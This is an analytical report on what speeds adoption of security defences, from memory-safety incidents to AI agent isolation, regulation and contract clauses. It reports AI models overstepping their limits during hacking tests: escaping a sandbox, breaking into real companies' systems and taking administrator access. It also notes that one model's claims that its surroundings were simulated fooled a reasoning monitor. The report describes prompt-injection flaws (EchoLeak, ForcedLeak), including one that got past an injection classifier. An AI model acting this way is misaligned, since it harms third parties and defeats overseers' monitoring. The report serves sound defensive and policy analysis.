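In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though that number began as a guess. The worm spread by guessing weak passwords, exploiting a mail program, and overflowing a buffer in a program that gave out information about a computer's users. That program read its input with gets, a C function that can't check whether the input fits in the buffer. Programmers at Berkeley published fixes within days, and within weeks DARPA funded CERT, a centre for coordinating responses to attacks. But a year later, the committee that wrote the first C standard kept gets, even though C already had a safer function, fgets.

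The Windows worms did more to change Microsoft's priorities. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001, and Nimda followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees, in his Trustworthy Computing memo, to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed old code. The Slammer and Blaster worms still caused severe disruption in 2003. Microsoft had published patches for the flaws behind Code Red, Slammer and Blaster at least three weeks before each worm appeared, but many customers hadn't installed them.

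Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, turned on a firewall without customers having to act. This firewall would have blocked Blaster's usual route into a home computer. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off. The service pack also brought stack canaries and non-executable data to many more computers. Microsoft had released a compiler with canaries within weeks of the Gates memo, so its engineers must have started on them before the memo. The worms probably had more effect on when customers got these defences than on whether anyone built them.

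In 2003, Microsoft's researchers also began Singularity, an experimental operating system written almost entirely in a memory-safe language. Microsoft gave the code to other researchers in 2008 but never sold the system as a product, and Windows stayed in C and C++.

Heartbleed, announced in April 2014, was a memory error in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys, and it affected about half a million websites. OpenSSL's developers released a patch the same day. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and a group of technology companies soon set up a fund for neglected open-source software. OpenBSD's developers copied the library and removed its custom memory handling, which had bypassed their system's hardened allocator. Google later started OSS-Fuzz, its free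 testing service, partly in response to Heartbleed, but OpenSSL is still written mainly in C.

WannaCry, in May 2017, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The attack used a memory error in an old version of the Windows file-sharing protocol, which Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Six weeks later another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw, because many organisations still hadn't installed the free patch despite the publicity around WannaCry.

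| Remedy | Ready before the incident? | Time from the incident to the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing gets from the C standard | Yes | 23 years after the Morris worm |
| Firewall on by default in Windows XP | Nearly; it shipped three months after Code Red | 3 years after Code Red, 1 year after Blaster |
| Fund for open-source security | No, but it needed only money | 17 days after Heartbleed |
| OSS-Fuzz | Partly; the testing method was old | 2 years and 8 months after Heartbleed |
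| Old file-sharing protocol off by default in most new copies of Windows 10 | Yes | 5 months after WannaCry |

Every remedy that arrived within a year was a patch, a changed setting, an organisation or money. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it is partly true by definition, because nobody can release an unfinished design within a month. The slow remedies are more informative. Replacing `gets` took little effort in any one program, yet the function stayed in the C standard until 2011, so a remedy can be ready and easy to apply and still be adopted late. WannaCry may not have caused the change in the last row, since Microsoft's engineers said they had planned it before the attack.

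Incidents may also lead people to invest in developing remedies that aren't ready yet. DARPA, which funded CERT after the Morris worm, later supported the research behind StackGuard, the first public stack canary. But StackGuard appeared more than nine years after the worm, and by then attackers had published instructions for smashing the stack, so we can't say how much the worm contributed to its development.

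The firewall is the best evidence here for the incentive explanation. Microsoft had built it and could have turned it on in 2001, but did so only after large customers had begun to consider leaving. But turning it on also stopped some programs from accepting connections they needed.

### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It let an outsider steal a user's data by sending an email, even if the user clicked nothing. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how the attack got past both a guardrail (Microsoft's injection classifier) and some incomplete isolation (fixed rules on links and outside content).

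Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and announced in June that it had finished the fix. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

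Microsoft responded with a patch and promised further layers of defence. A month later, it described its general approach. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported an earlier leak, the company used a fixed rule to block that way of sending data out, then looked for variants to block. This is a narrow form of isolation, because it blocks known routes out but still lets the model read strangers' text and private data together. Gruss considers that mixture the basic design flaw and thinks a lasting fix has to separate the two.

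Microsoft had a design that does this, called FIDES, which its researchers published in May 2025. A year later, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental, opt-in version for Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. The announcement doesn't mention EchoLeak, and Microsoft might well have released FIDES on the same schedule if EchoLeak had never happened. The announcement also says that most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a homemade list of approved items. Microsoft had reason to overstate this because it was promoting an alternative, but if the description is accurate, EchoLeak had done little to change ordinary practice in eleven months.

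Gruss had warned in June 2025 that Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, might have a similar weakness. Seven weeks later, Noma Security reported one, which it named ForcedLeak. Text from a stranger could make an agent leak customer records. Salesforce had isolated its agents with a list of approved web domains but had not kept the list up to date. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the registration of one listed domain had expired, so anyone could have bought it for as little as $5.

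Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking its agents from sending data to any address not on a trusted list. Enforcement began on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk an interruption. As with the Windows firewall, the vendor made an existing kind of limit compulsory and accepted that some customers' systems might stop working. Such a list doesn't stop data from leaving through an approved address, which is how files left Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

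ForcedLeak is the best example so far of an agent flaw speeding the adoption of isolation, and the fix took little work and was nearly ready. But EchoLeak and ForcedLeak are weak evidence of how a disaster would affect adoption, because researchers found both flaws and neither has a known victim.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and September 2026 did have victims. Companies test how well their models can hack by giving them fictional targets, usually in an environment with no internet access. In several tests, models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

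For Anthropic, Meta and Google, the isolation was missing because of a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing partner, had left access open. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and that Irregular attributed this to the same security problems. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on the testing procedures.

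OpenAI's case was different because it already had a sandbox in place, and its models broke out. They used previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox relied on to install software, and eventually entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested the sandbox beforehand.

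| Company | What failed | Response | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a service available inside the sandbox | More isolated sandboxes, tighter network limits and compulsory monitoring | Architecture of its research systems, plus guardrails |
| Anthropic | Internet access left open in a partner's environment | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation and new rules for partners | Guardrail, plus architecture of high-risk tests |
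| Meta | Internet access left open in a partner's environment | An investigation, with a full retrospective promised | Not stated at first |
| Google | Internet access left open in a partner's environment | Changes to the partner's testing process | Procedure |

The responses came much faster than those to the Windows worms. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August, and Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records without finding another as serious. Two of the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and they might never have known if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its incident.

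Several of the remedies already existed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's main defence had been the configuration of the test environment. Partners must now confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, which takes very little effort compared with the test itself.

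Other changes disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company paused some training to strengthen its research systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. This counts against the idea that incidents speed up only easy remedies. It fits the incentive explanation better, because the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had to worry about its own losses as well as others'.

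The incidents also provide evidence on how isolation and guardrails compare. Anthropic's September assessment concludes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on records of the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

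Better training helped, but not enough to replace isolation. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had also removed some of its usual guardrails for the original tests, as is normal when measuring a model's capabilities. It believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

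These reforms mostly concern the companies' own training and testing. A sealed test usually doesn't need the internet, so isolating it removes nothing the agent needs. A customer's email assistant is harder to isolate, and the 2026 incidents haven't yet led to a comparable change for such assistants.

### Steady losses and flaws found by AI

Some evidence suggests that an accumulation of ordinary flaws matters more than any single disaster. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) records three later flaws that Google patched after researchers disclosed them, and OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records another, fixed before any known harm. A vendor could treat each flaw as one more bug to patch, or decide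 that patching had become too expensive.

Google's Android team seems to have reached the second conclusion about memory errors. It moved to safe languages after years of counting routine vulnerabilities. Android's closest approach to a disaster was Stagefright, a set of flaws in its media software that researchers announced in 2015. Google responded with monthly security updates, and a year later it divided the media software into smaller, sandboxed parts. It turned to safe languages for most new code several years after that.

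A simple comparison shows why a steady flow of flaws can matter more. Suppose a vendor deals with *n* flaws a year, each costing it *c*, and expects to keep the product for *T* years. If a redesign would remove nearly all of these flaws, it pays for itself when

*n* × *c* × *T* > *R*

where *R* is the cost of the redesign. With 20 flaws a year at $100,000 each over five years, patching costs $10 million, so a $15 million redesign isn't worthwhile. If the number of flaws doubles, patching costs $20 million and the redesign is cheaper. A disaster may cause a large loss in one year without changing *n*, so a vendor that considers it unlikely to recur could reasonably keep patching. The formula counts only the vendor's own costs. If customers bear most of the losses, *c* is too small and the redesign comes too late.

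AI is likely to increase *n*. Semafor reports that Google has identified the first attack it has seen in which the attackers used AI to find a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws with AI. But AI can also write patches and help with redesigns, which lowers *c* and *R*. A vendor that can find and patch flaws almost for free has less reason to change its design, provided its customers install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

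Anthropic's history gives this view some support. In April 2026, before it knew of any of the test incidents, the company began a broad effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says it acted because its models had become more capable and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. Fear of an attack was enough to make the company adopt isolation, but the effort overlooked tests run by outside partners, which Anthropic dealt with only after the incidents.

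A disaster involving agents could still speed adoption much more than any incident so far. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that personal agents connected by email, Slack and shared documents have what a worm needs. Such a worm could hit many vendors' customers in the same week, which would make it hard for any vendor to treat the problem as one more bug. Rules that follow incidents are a separate route to adoption. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) has already urged the US government to require containment in tests without waiting for a worse incident.

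### Separating the effect of an incident from the trend

Deciding between these views would take a record of many vendors, showing when each one turned on each defence. For a given incident, researchers could then calculate

effect = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) − (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the shares of affected vendors using the defence before and after the incident, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the same shares for similar unaffected vendors. If use rose from 20% to 60% among affected vendors and from 20% to 35% among the others, the incident would account for 25 percentage points of the rise among affected vendors.

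Comparing affected companies with unaffected ones would underestimate the effect of incidents that frighten the whole industry. Anthropic, for example, searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, so it shouldn't be counted as unaffected. Researchers could also compare adoption after an incident with the trend over the previous two or three years. They would need to use only documents written before the incident to judge whether each remedy was ready, because a defence that spread quickly tends to look ready in hindsight.

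If incidents mainly speed up adoption of remedies that already exist, the use of approved-address lists and sandboxes should jump within a year of a serious leak, while data-flow isolation continues on its earlier trend. If disasters lead to new designs, data-flow isolation should also rise faster than before, perhaps over three years. If steady losses matter most, adoption should follow the cumulative number of flaws, with no particular jump after the worst one.

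Microsoft controls both Copilot, which had the EchoLeak flaw, and FIDES, a working version of the design that Gruss's diagnosis calls for. If Microsoft turns FIDES on by default soon after a damaging attack, with the software otherwise unchanged, that would be strong evidence that incidents speed adoption. If it does so after a release that makes labelling easier or agents more reliable, the earlier drawbacks probably caused the delay.

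## Whether regulation, procurement and liability speed adoption

Governments can change how much unsafe software costs its vendor without waiting for an incident. The United States has mostly given advice on memory safety. The European Union has passed binding laws, but their main requirements are only starting to apply, so there is little evidence yet of their effect. Neither has required developers to isolate their AI agents.

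### American advice and its deadline

In November 2022 the NSA published guidance on preventing memory errors. A year later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seven partner agencies from five countries went further in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023). They urged every software maker to publish a plan for eliminating memory errors and to name the senior staff responsible for it. They argued in part that because vendors and customers already spend heavily on patching, a vendor that switched to a safe language would later recover some of the cost.

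In a February 2024 report, the White House (2024) repeated the call for safe languages and asked researchers to find better ways to measure software security.

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI published a list of bad practices for software used in critical infrastructure. It gave vendors until 1 January 2026 to publish a memory-safety roadmap for existing products written in memory-unsafe languages, and described failure to do so as dangerous. The revised list, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), took account of 78 public comments. It kept the deadline but exempted products whose support ends before 2030, and it asked vendors to show that their roadmaps would significantly reduce memory errors. But the guidance is explicitly non-binding, so vendors were not required to meet the deadline.

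Some people in industry read the advice as more demanding than it was. Testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) described it as guiding makers of infrastructure devices to rewrite all their C and C++ code. The list of bad practices calls for a plan for priority code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption, and suggests that vendors start with new components and add mitigations to old ones. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports a more plausible concern, that the list could become the starting point for a system of software liability. A court deciding whether a vendor had been careless might well consider what the government had called dangerous.

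Vendors responded most readily to the least demanding request, CISA's Secure by Design pledge. Some 300 companies signed it, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The pledge lets each company choose which class of vulnerability to reduce, so a company can keep its promise by working on SQL injection without changing its C code. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* list achievements such as Amazon's cloud division adding passkeys, a replacement for passwords. F5, which makes networking and security products, published a memory-safety roadmap that commits it to steadily reducing its high-risk unsafe code, but there is little public sign that most other vendors did the same.

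This response fits both explanations for late adoption. Vendors may have avoided roadmaps because nobody penalised them, or because they saw no affordable way to replace their old code. A voluntary campaign can't show which reason applied, since it changes neither the vendors' losses nor the cost of the work.

### What changed in Washington

Two of the officials who led Secure by Design, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025. CISA's acting director said that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The NSA (2025) and CISA continued to recommend memory-safe languages under the new administration, releasing further guidance in June.

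Federal purchasing changed more. The White House budget office had required agencies to collect a form in which software suppliers attested that they followed secure development practices. Three weeks after the roadmap deadline, the office's director, Vought (2026), ended that requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies may still use the form and may write their own contract terms, such as a right to request a list of a product's components. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules.

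The form didn't require memory-safe languages, so ending it had no direct effect on memory safety. However, ending it removed a way for the government to set the same requirement for every supplier later. Vought argues that no single method suits all agencies, which is reasonable because their risks differ. But if dozens of agencies write their own terms, a company that sells to all of them could face more paperwork than before.

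### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design new products with security that suits the risks, ship them with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

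The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require memory-safe languages. It requires manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can get into a product and to reduce the impact of incidents with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". A vendor could plausibly satisfy this by adding stack canaries and address randomisation to an old C program. The Act's ban on known vulnerabilities doesn't cover memory errors that nobody has found yet. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards under the Act, which could be stricter.

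The Act could still encourage safer designs by making each flaw more expensive for the vendor. The vendor must report attacks that exploit the flaw and provide a free patch, and may also be fined.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so manufacturers can be liable for some of the damage its defects cause. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court will presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if an attacker exploited the defect.

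However, the directive covers a narrow range of losses. It compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If an attacker uses a memory error in a home storage device to destroy a family's photos, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a company that lost its records in the same attack could not claim under the directive. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so a company whose AI agent paid a fraudster would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national laws.

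### Specifying safety without naming a product

Neither EU law defines memory safety. In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, Watson and colleagues argue that buyers and regulators need a neutral definition before they can require memory safety. A government department that required Rust would exclude CHERI, even though either could stop the buffer overflow in the login program. That would be a problem because public buyers often need competing bids. A requirement for "strong memory safety" could admit both, if a standard defined the term and a way to test for it.

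The extended version of the article gives examples of the rules that such a standard would make possible:

- A smartphone's operating system and network-facing apps would need at least probabilistic protection for pointers within five years, and strong memory safety within fifteen.
- Wireless access points, cars and smart locks shipped after 2034 would need strong memory safety.
- Customers of certain cloud services could keep running old, unsafe applications, but only inside sandboxes, virtual machines or similar limits.

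In the first example, vendors get credit for mitigations they can add now but are told that these won't be enough later. Watson and colleagues also want the standard to define several levels of assurance, so that a buyer can pay for as much assurance as the product needs.

Slashdot's *Google Calls for Measurable Memory-Safety Standards for Software* quotes a Google post that makes a similar proposal, asking for specific, measurable criteria for different levels of memory safety. *Announcing the Release of “The Memory Safety Continuum”* (Balter and Shamrell-Harrington, 2025) presents an OpenSSF guide that treats memory safety as a spectrum, on which a team can find its position and plan the next step. This helps teams that want to improve, but a buyer also needs a fixed threshold to check suppliers against.

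A mandate's timing is harder to get right than its wording. According to Watson and colleagues, regulators can reasonably require safe products only once they are widely available, but vendors will make them available sooner if they expect a requirement. Announcing the rules years in advance is one way around this circularity. If a mandate arrives before the technology is ready, or covers uses the technology doesn't suit, the resulting failures could discredit memory safety in general. They count this among the greatest risks to adoption. Several of them would gain from a mandate for the technologies they build, so their warning against a hasty one deserves some weight.

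### What binds the developers of agents

As of late 2026, major AI laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their plans and report incidents. None of them requires containment, policy gates or data-flow isolation.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
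| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models | August 2025 |
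| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Allow human oversight and resist attacks | Originally August 2026; in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of these rules to as late as December 2027 |

The state laws address much larger disasters than a fraudulent payment. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These laws apply only to the companies that train the largest models, so they don't cover a small firm that builds an email agent on a model it rents.

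These laws could still make isolation binding indirectly. Under SB 53, a developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise in it to isolate agents would become enforceable. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little. The auditors in Illinois may also struggle to check whether a company has kept a promise as vague as using "appropriate safeguards".

The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, but lets providers choose the defence. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. The Cyber Resilience Act may affect more agents because it covers downloadable software, such as a programming agent, whatever its purpose. It generally doesn't cover agents that run entirely as web services.

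Researchers could use that difference to measure the law's effect by recording the share of downloadable agents and the share of web-based agents that have isolation on by default, before and after December 2027. If the share rises faster among downloadable agents, the Act is a likely cause. Comparing only the later figures would be misleading, because downloadable agents can often reach users' files, which already gives vendors a reason to isolate them.

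The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards the next month. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must use its catalogue of security controls for their own systems. NIST has been adapting that catalogue to AI agents. If the adapted catalogue required isolation, agencies could pass the requirement on to their suppliers without a new law.

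### The case against mandating a design

A legislator who wanted to require isolation would have to decide which kind. In 2025 CaMeL might have looked like the obvious choice because of its results on AgentDojo. A law requiring it would have forced companies to use a design that later tests showed was slow and poor at tasks that need a change of plan, and might have kept them from switching to a better one such as Prudentia.

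One design is also unlikely to suit every job. FORGE helped agents in a simulated airline but hindered them on AgentDojo, so a law based on the airline result would work badly for a general assistant.

A company can also comply with a design rule and still be insecure. Claude Cowork, for example, would have met a legal requirement for a sandbox even while files could be sent out through an approved address. Vought's two-page memo makes a similar complaint about the attestation form, saying it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The memo gives no evidence for this, but the risk is real whenever inspectors can check compliance more easily than security.

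These are good reasons not to write a particular architecture into law. But if a law requires only "appropriate" measures, a vendor can decide that a guardrail is appropriate and leave its customers to bear the losses when it fails. Waiting for a perfect design could also delay isolation indefinitely.

Some design rules are simple enough to avoid most of these objections. Since April 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices. An inspector can check this by comparing two devices, and manufacturers don't need new technology to comply. A rule requiring AI companies to cut off internet access while testing their models' hacking ability might be similarly practical. It is much harder to write a short rule for what an email agent may do.

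### A clause that specifies a guarantee

A contract can avoid naming a design by stating what the agent must never do and how the buyer will check. Suppose a manufacturer is buying an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The contract might include this clause, with numbers chosen for illustration:

1. Content from outside the Buyer's organisation must not cause the agent to change a supplier's bank details, pay an account that is not on the Buyer's supplier register, or pay more than the matching purchase order allows.
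2. Paragraph 1 must hold whatever the agent's models output after they receive such content.
3. A change or payment that a named employee approves does not breach paragraph 1 if the approval screen showed the actual account details and amount, and not a model's summary of them.
4. Before the Buyer accepts the agent, and after any change to its tools, permissions or enforcement software, an independent tester who knows the design will spend ten working days trying to breach paragraph 1. The tester may replace the output of any model that has received outside content.
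5. With the same settings, the agent must correctly process at least 190 of 200 ordinary invoices that the Buyer selects, with no more than 20 requests for approval.
6. The Supplier will compensate the Buyer for losses that result from a breach of paragraph 1, up to an agreed limit, whether or not the Supplier was careless.

To test the agent against the invoice scam, the tester would send an email containing new bank details, then enter the command a fooled model would give to change them. All three kinds of isolation could pass this test, because each can block the change without relying on a model's judgement.

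An agent protected only by guardrails would fail the test, because the tester can replace the output of the main model and of any model that reviews its actions. The clause therefore requires isolation but doesn't favor any one kind. For an agent that can do less damage, the buyer could choose a lower level of assurance, such as a maximum success rate for adaptive attacks, which guardrails could meet.

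Paragraph 2 lets the tester control only models that have received outside content, which keeps CaMeL and FIDES eligible. Both trust a planner that hasn't yet read anything untrusted, so they could fail if the tester controlled every model from the start. But the limit leaves a gap if an employee pastes in an attacker's text and the software treats it as the employee's own request. A buyer could close the gap by stating that pasted text counts as outside content, though the software would then probably need a fixed payment rule as well as data-flow labels.

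Paragraph 5 prevents a supplier from meeting the guarantee with an agent that refuses to do anything. It also limits approvals, to guard against approval fatigue. Paragraph 6 covers flaws that the tester misses and makes the supplier bear losses that would otherwise fall on the buyer. The clause still leaves gaps. For example, an agent could pay a false invoice from an approved supplier if the invoice matched a real purchase order, or write a misleading summary that leads an employee to make a bad payment.

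A small manufacturer probably couldn't persuade a large AI vendor to accept these terms. A federal agency might, and Vought leaves agencies free to try. But if each agency wrote its own version, vendors would have to pay for a different test each time. A standards body could publish one clause with blanks for the forbidden actions, the limits and the compensation, along with a common test method. Vendors could then reuse much of the test evidence for each new customer, and small buyers could ask for the same guarantee without negotiating it themselves.

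## Estimating when isolation will become the default for agents

Few buyers will negotiate a contract clause about isolation. Most companies that deploy agents will use whatever protection the vendor has turned on. In late 2026, that protection often includes containment and sometimes a simple policy gate. No major product is known to use data-flow isolation by default.

### What agents ship with in late 2026

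Isolation is closest to being the default for agents that run on a vendor's servers. Anthropic runs claude.ai's code in temporary containers on its own servers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer with limited network access. Customers of these products get isolation without having to choose it.

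Programming agents that run on a developer's own computer differ in whether they are isolated by default. In *Agenten-Sandbox*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the documentation of four popular ones in October 2026.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | Network access inside the sandbox | A gap in the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | No | Adjustable | On Windows, the network limits work only if programs respect them |
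| Claude Code | No | Approved domains only, and the list starts empty | Commands can read most of the computer |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Off | A single option turns off both the sandbox and approvals |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Common sources of software packages only | The agent can read files outside the project without asking |

Cornelißen found that part of the agent runs outside the sandbox in all four products. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and the programs they start. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Local servers that link the agent to other software through MCP, a common standard for agent tools, run with the user's full access. By default, a sandboxed command can read the credentials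 file that Anthropic's red team stole, though the network limits should stop it from sending the file to an unapproved address.

Anthropic leaves this sandbox off by default even though it cut permission requests by 84%. Compatibility may be part of the reason, since its instructions include fixes for what it breaks. GitHub (2026) also leaves Copilot's sandbox off by default. Once a developer turns it on, a command fails if the operating system can't enforce the limits, instead of running unprotected. GitHub also lets companies require the sandbox, with settings that their developers can't loosen.

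The policy gates in these products are simple. OpenAI lets Codex users write rules that allow, forbid, or require approval for commands outside the sandbox, based on how each command begins. Such a rule can block a program by name, but it can't compare a payment with a purchase order. Salesforce's mandatory list of trusted addresses is closer to a default gate for business agents, though it checks only where data goes.

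For data-flow isolation, the Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL as a design pattern and doesn't name a product that uses it. Microsoft has released FIDES only as an experimental option for developers.

### How many agents have isolation in practice

Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 widely used agents using public information available as of 31 December 2025. They found documented sandboxes or virtual machines for nine, mostly programming tools and browser agents. Of the 13 products for automating business tasks, seven offered customers optional guardrails but documented no containment. Some vendors may isolate their agents without saying so publicly, so the true number may be higher. The index also leaves out agents that only write code, such as Copilot, and it predates the sandboxes that vendors released in 2026.

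A small survey suggests that many people don't use the sandboxes available to them. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of programming agents and found that 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it and nine thought it wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis recruited from personal contacts, a Zurich startup community and a university course, and calls the results anecdotal. The results give some support to both explanations for late adoption, but a change of default would most help the larger group, who had never considered using a sandbox.

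Companies that build their own agents may be further behind. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes attacks on two such systems. Both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, read and write any file, and connect to outside addresses. Two systems are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but both were large deployments that lacked basic restrictions.

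People also turn isolation off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's approval requests frustrated users, some of whom switched to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI responded by having a second model review any action that needs to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three actions ended with a request to the user.

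This arrangement makes the sandbox much easier to use, but about 7% of actions still run outside it because a model judged them safe. Those actions rely on a guardrail instead of the sandbox for protection. OpenAI combines sandboxes and automatic review in the same way for its internal long-running agents.

### When isolation pays for a deployer

A deployer that already has guardrails would save money by adding isolation if

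*n* × *p* × *L* × *b* > *c* + *v* + *e*

The left side is the loss the deployer expects from attacks each year. Attackers make *n* attempts a year, guardrails fail to stop a share *p* of them, each successful attack causes a loss *L*, and the deployer bears a share *b* of that loss. The right side is the yearly cost of isolation, made up of the added running cost *c*, the value *v* of tasks the agent no longer finishes, and the engineering cost *e*.

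Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a year and 100 of them contain an attack. Guardrails fail against 1% of attacks, each success costs $200,000, and the company bears half. All of these figures are assumptions. The company's expected loss is

100 × 0.01 × $200,000 × 0.5 = $100,000

The next table gives assumed figures for the drawbacks of a data-flow design. The increase in tokens and the drop in finished tasks are close to CaMeL's published results, and the other figures are invented.

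| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | A task normally costs 10 cents, and isolation adds 18 cents | $180,000 |
| Lost tasks | The agent fails 7 more tasks in every 100, each worth $1 | $70,000 |
| Engineering | Part of a specialist's time | $100,000 |
| Total | | $350,000 |

This company should keep its guardrails and do without data-flow isolation, even if the law made it pay for all the damage, because its expected loss would then be only $200,000. Liability would matter more if each successful attack cost $500,000. The company would still refuse isolation because it would expect to lose only $250,000 itself, although the total expected loss of $500,000 would justify the cost. With these costs, weak incentives are the obstacle only when the total expected loss is between $350,000 and $700,000 a year. Below that range, isolation costs more than it's worth,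 and above it, the company would isolate the agent to reduce its own losses.

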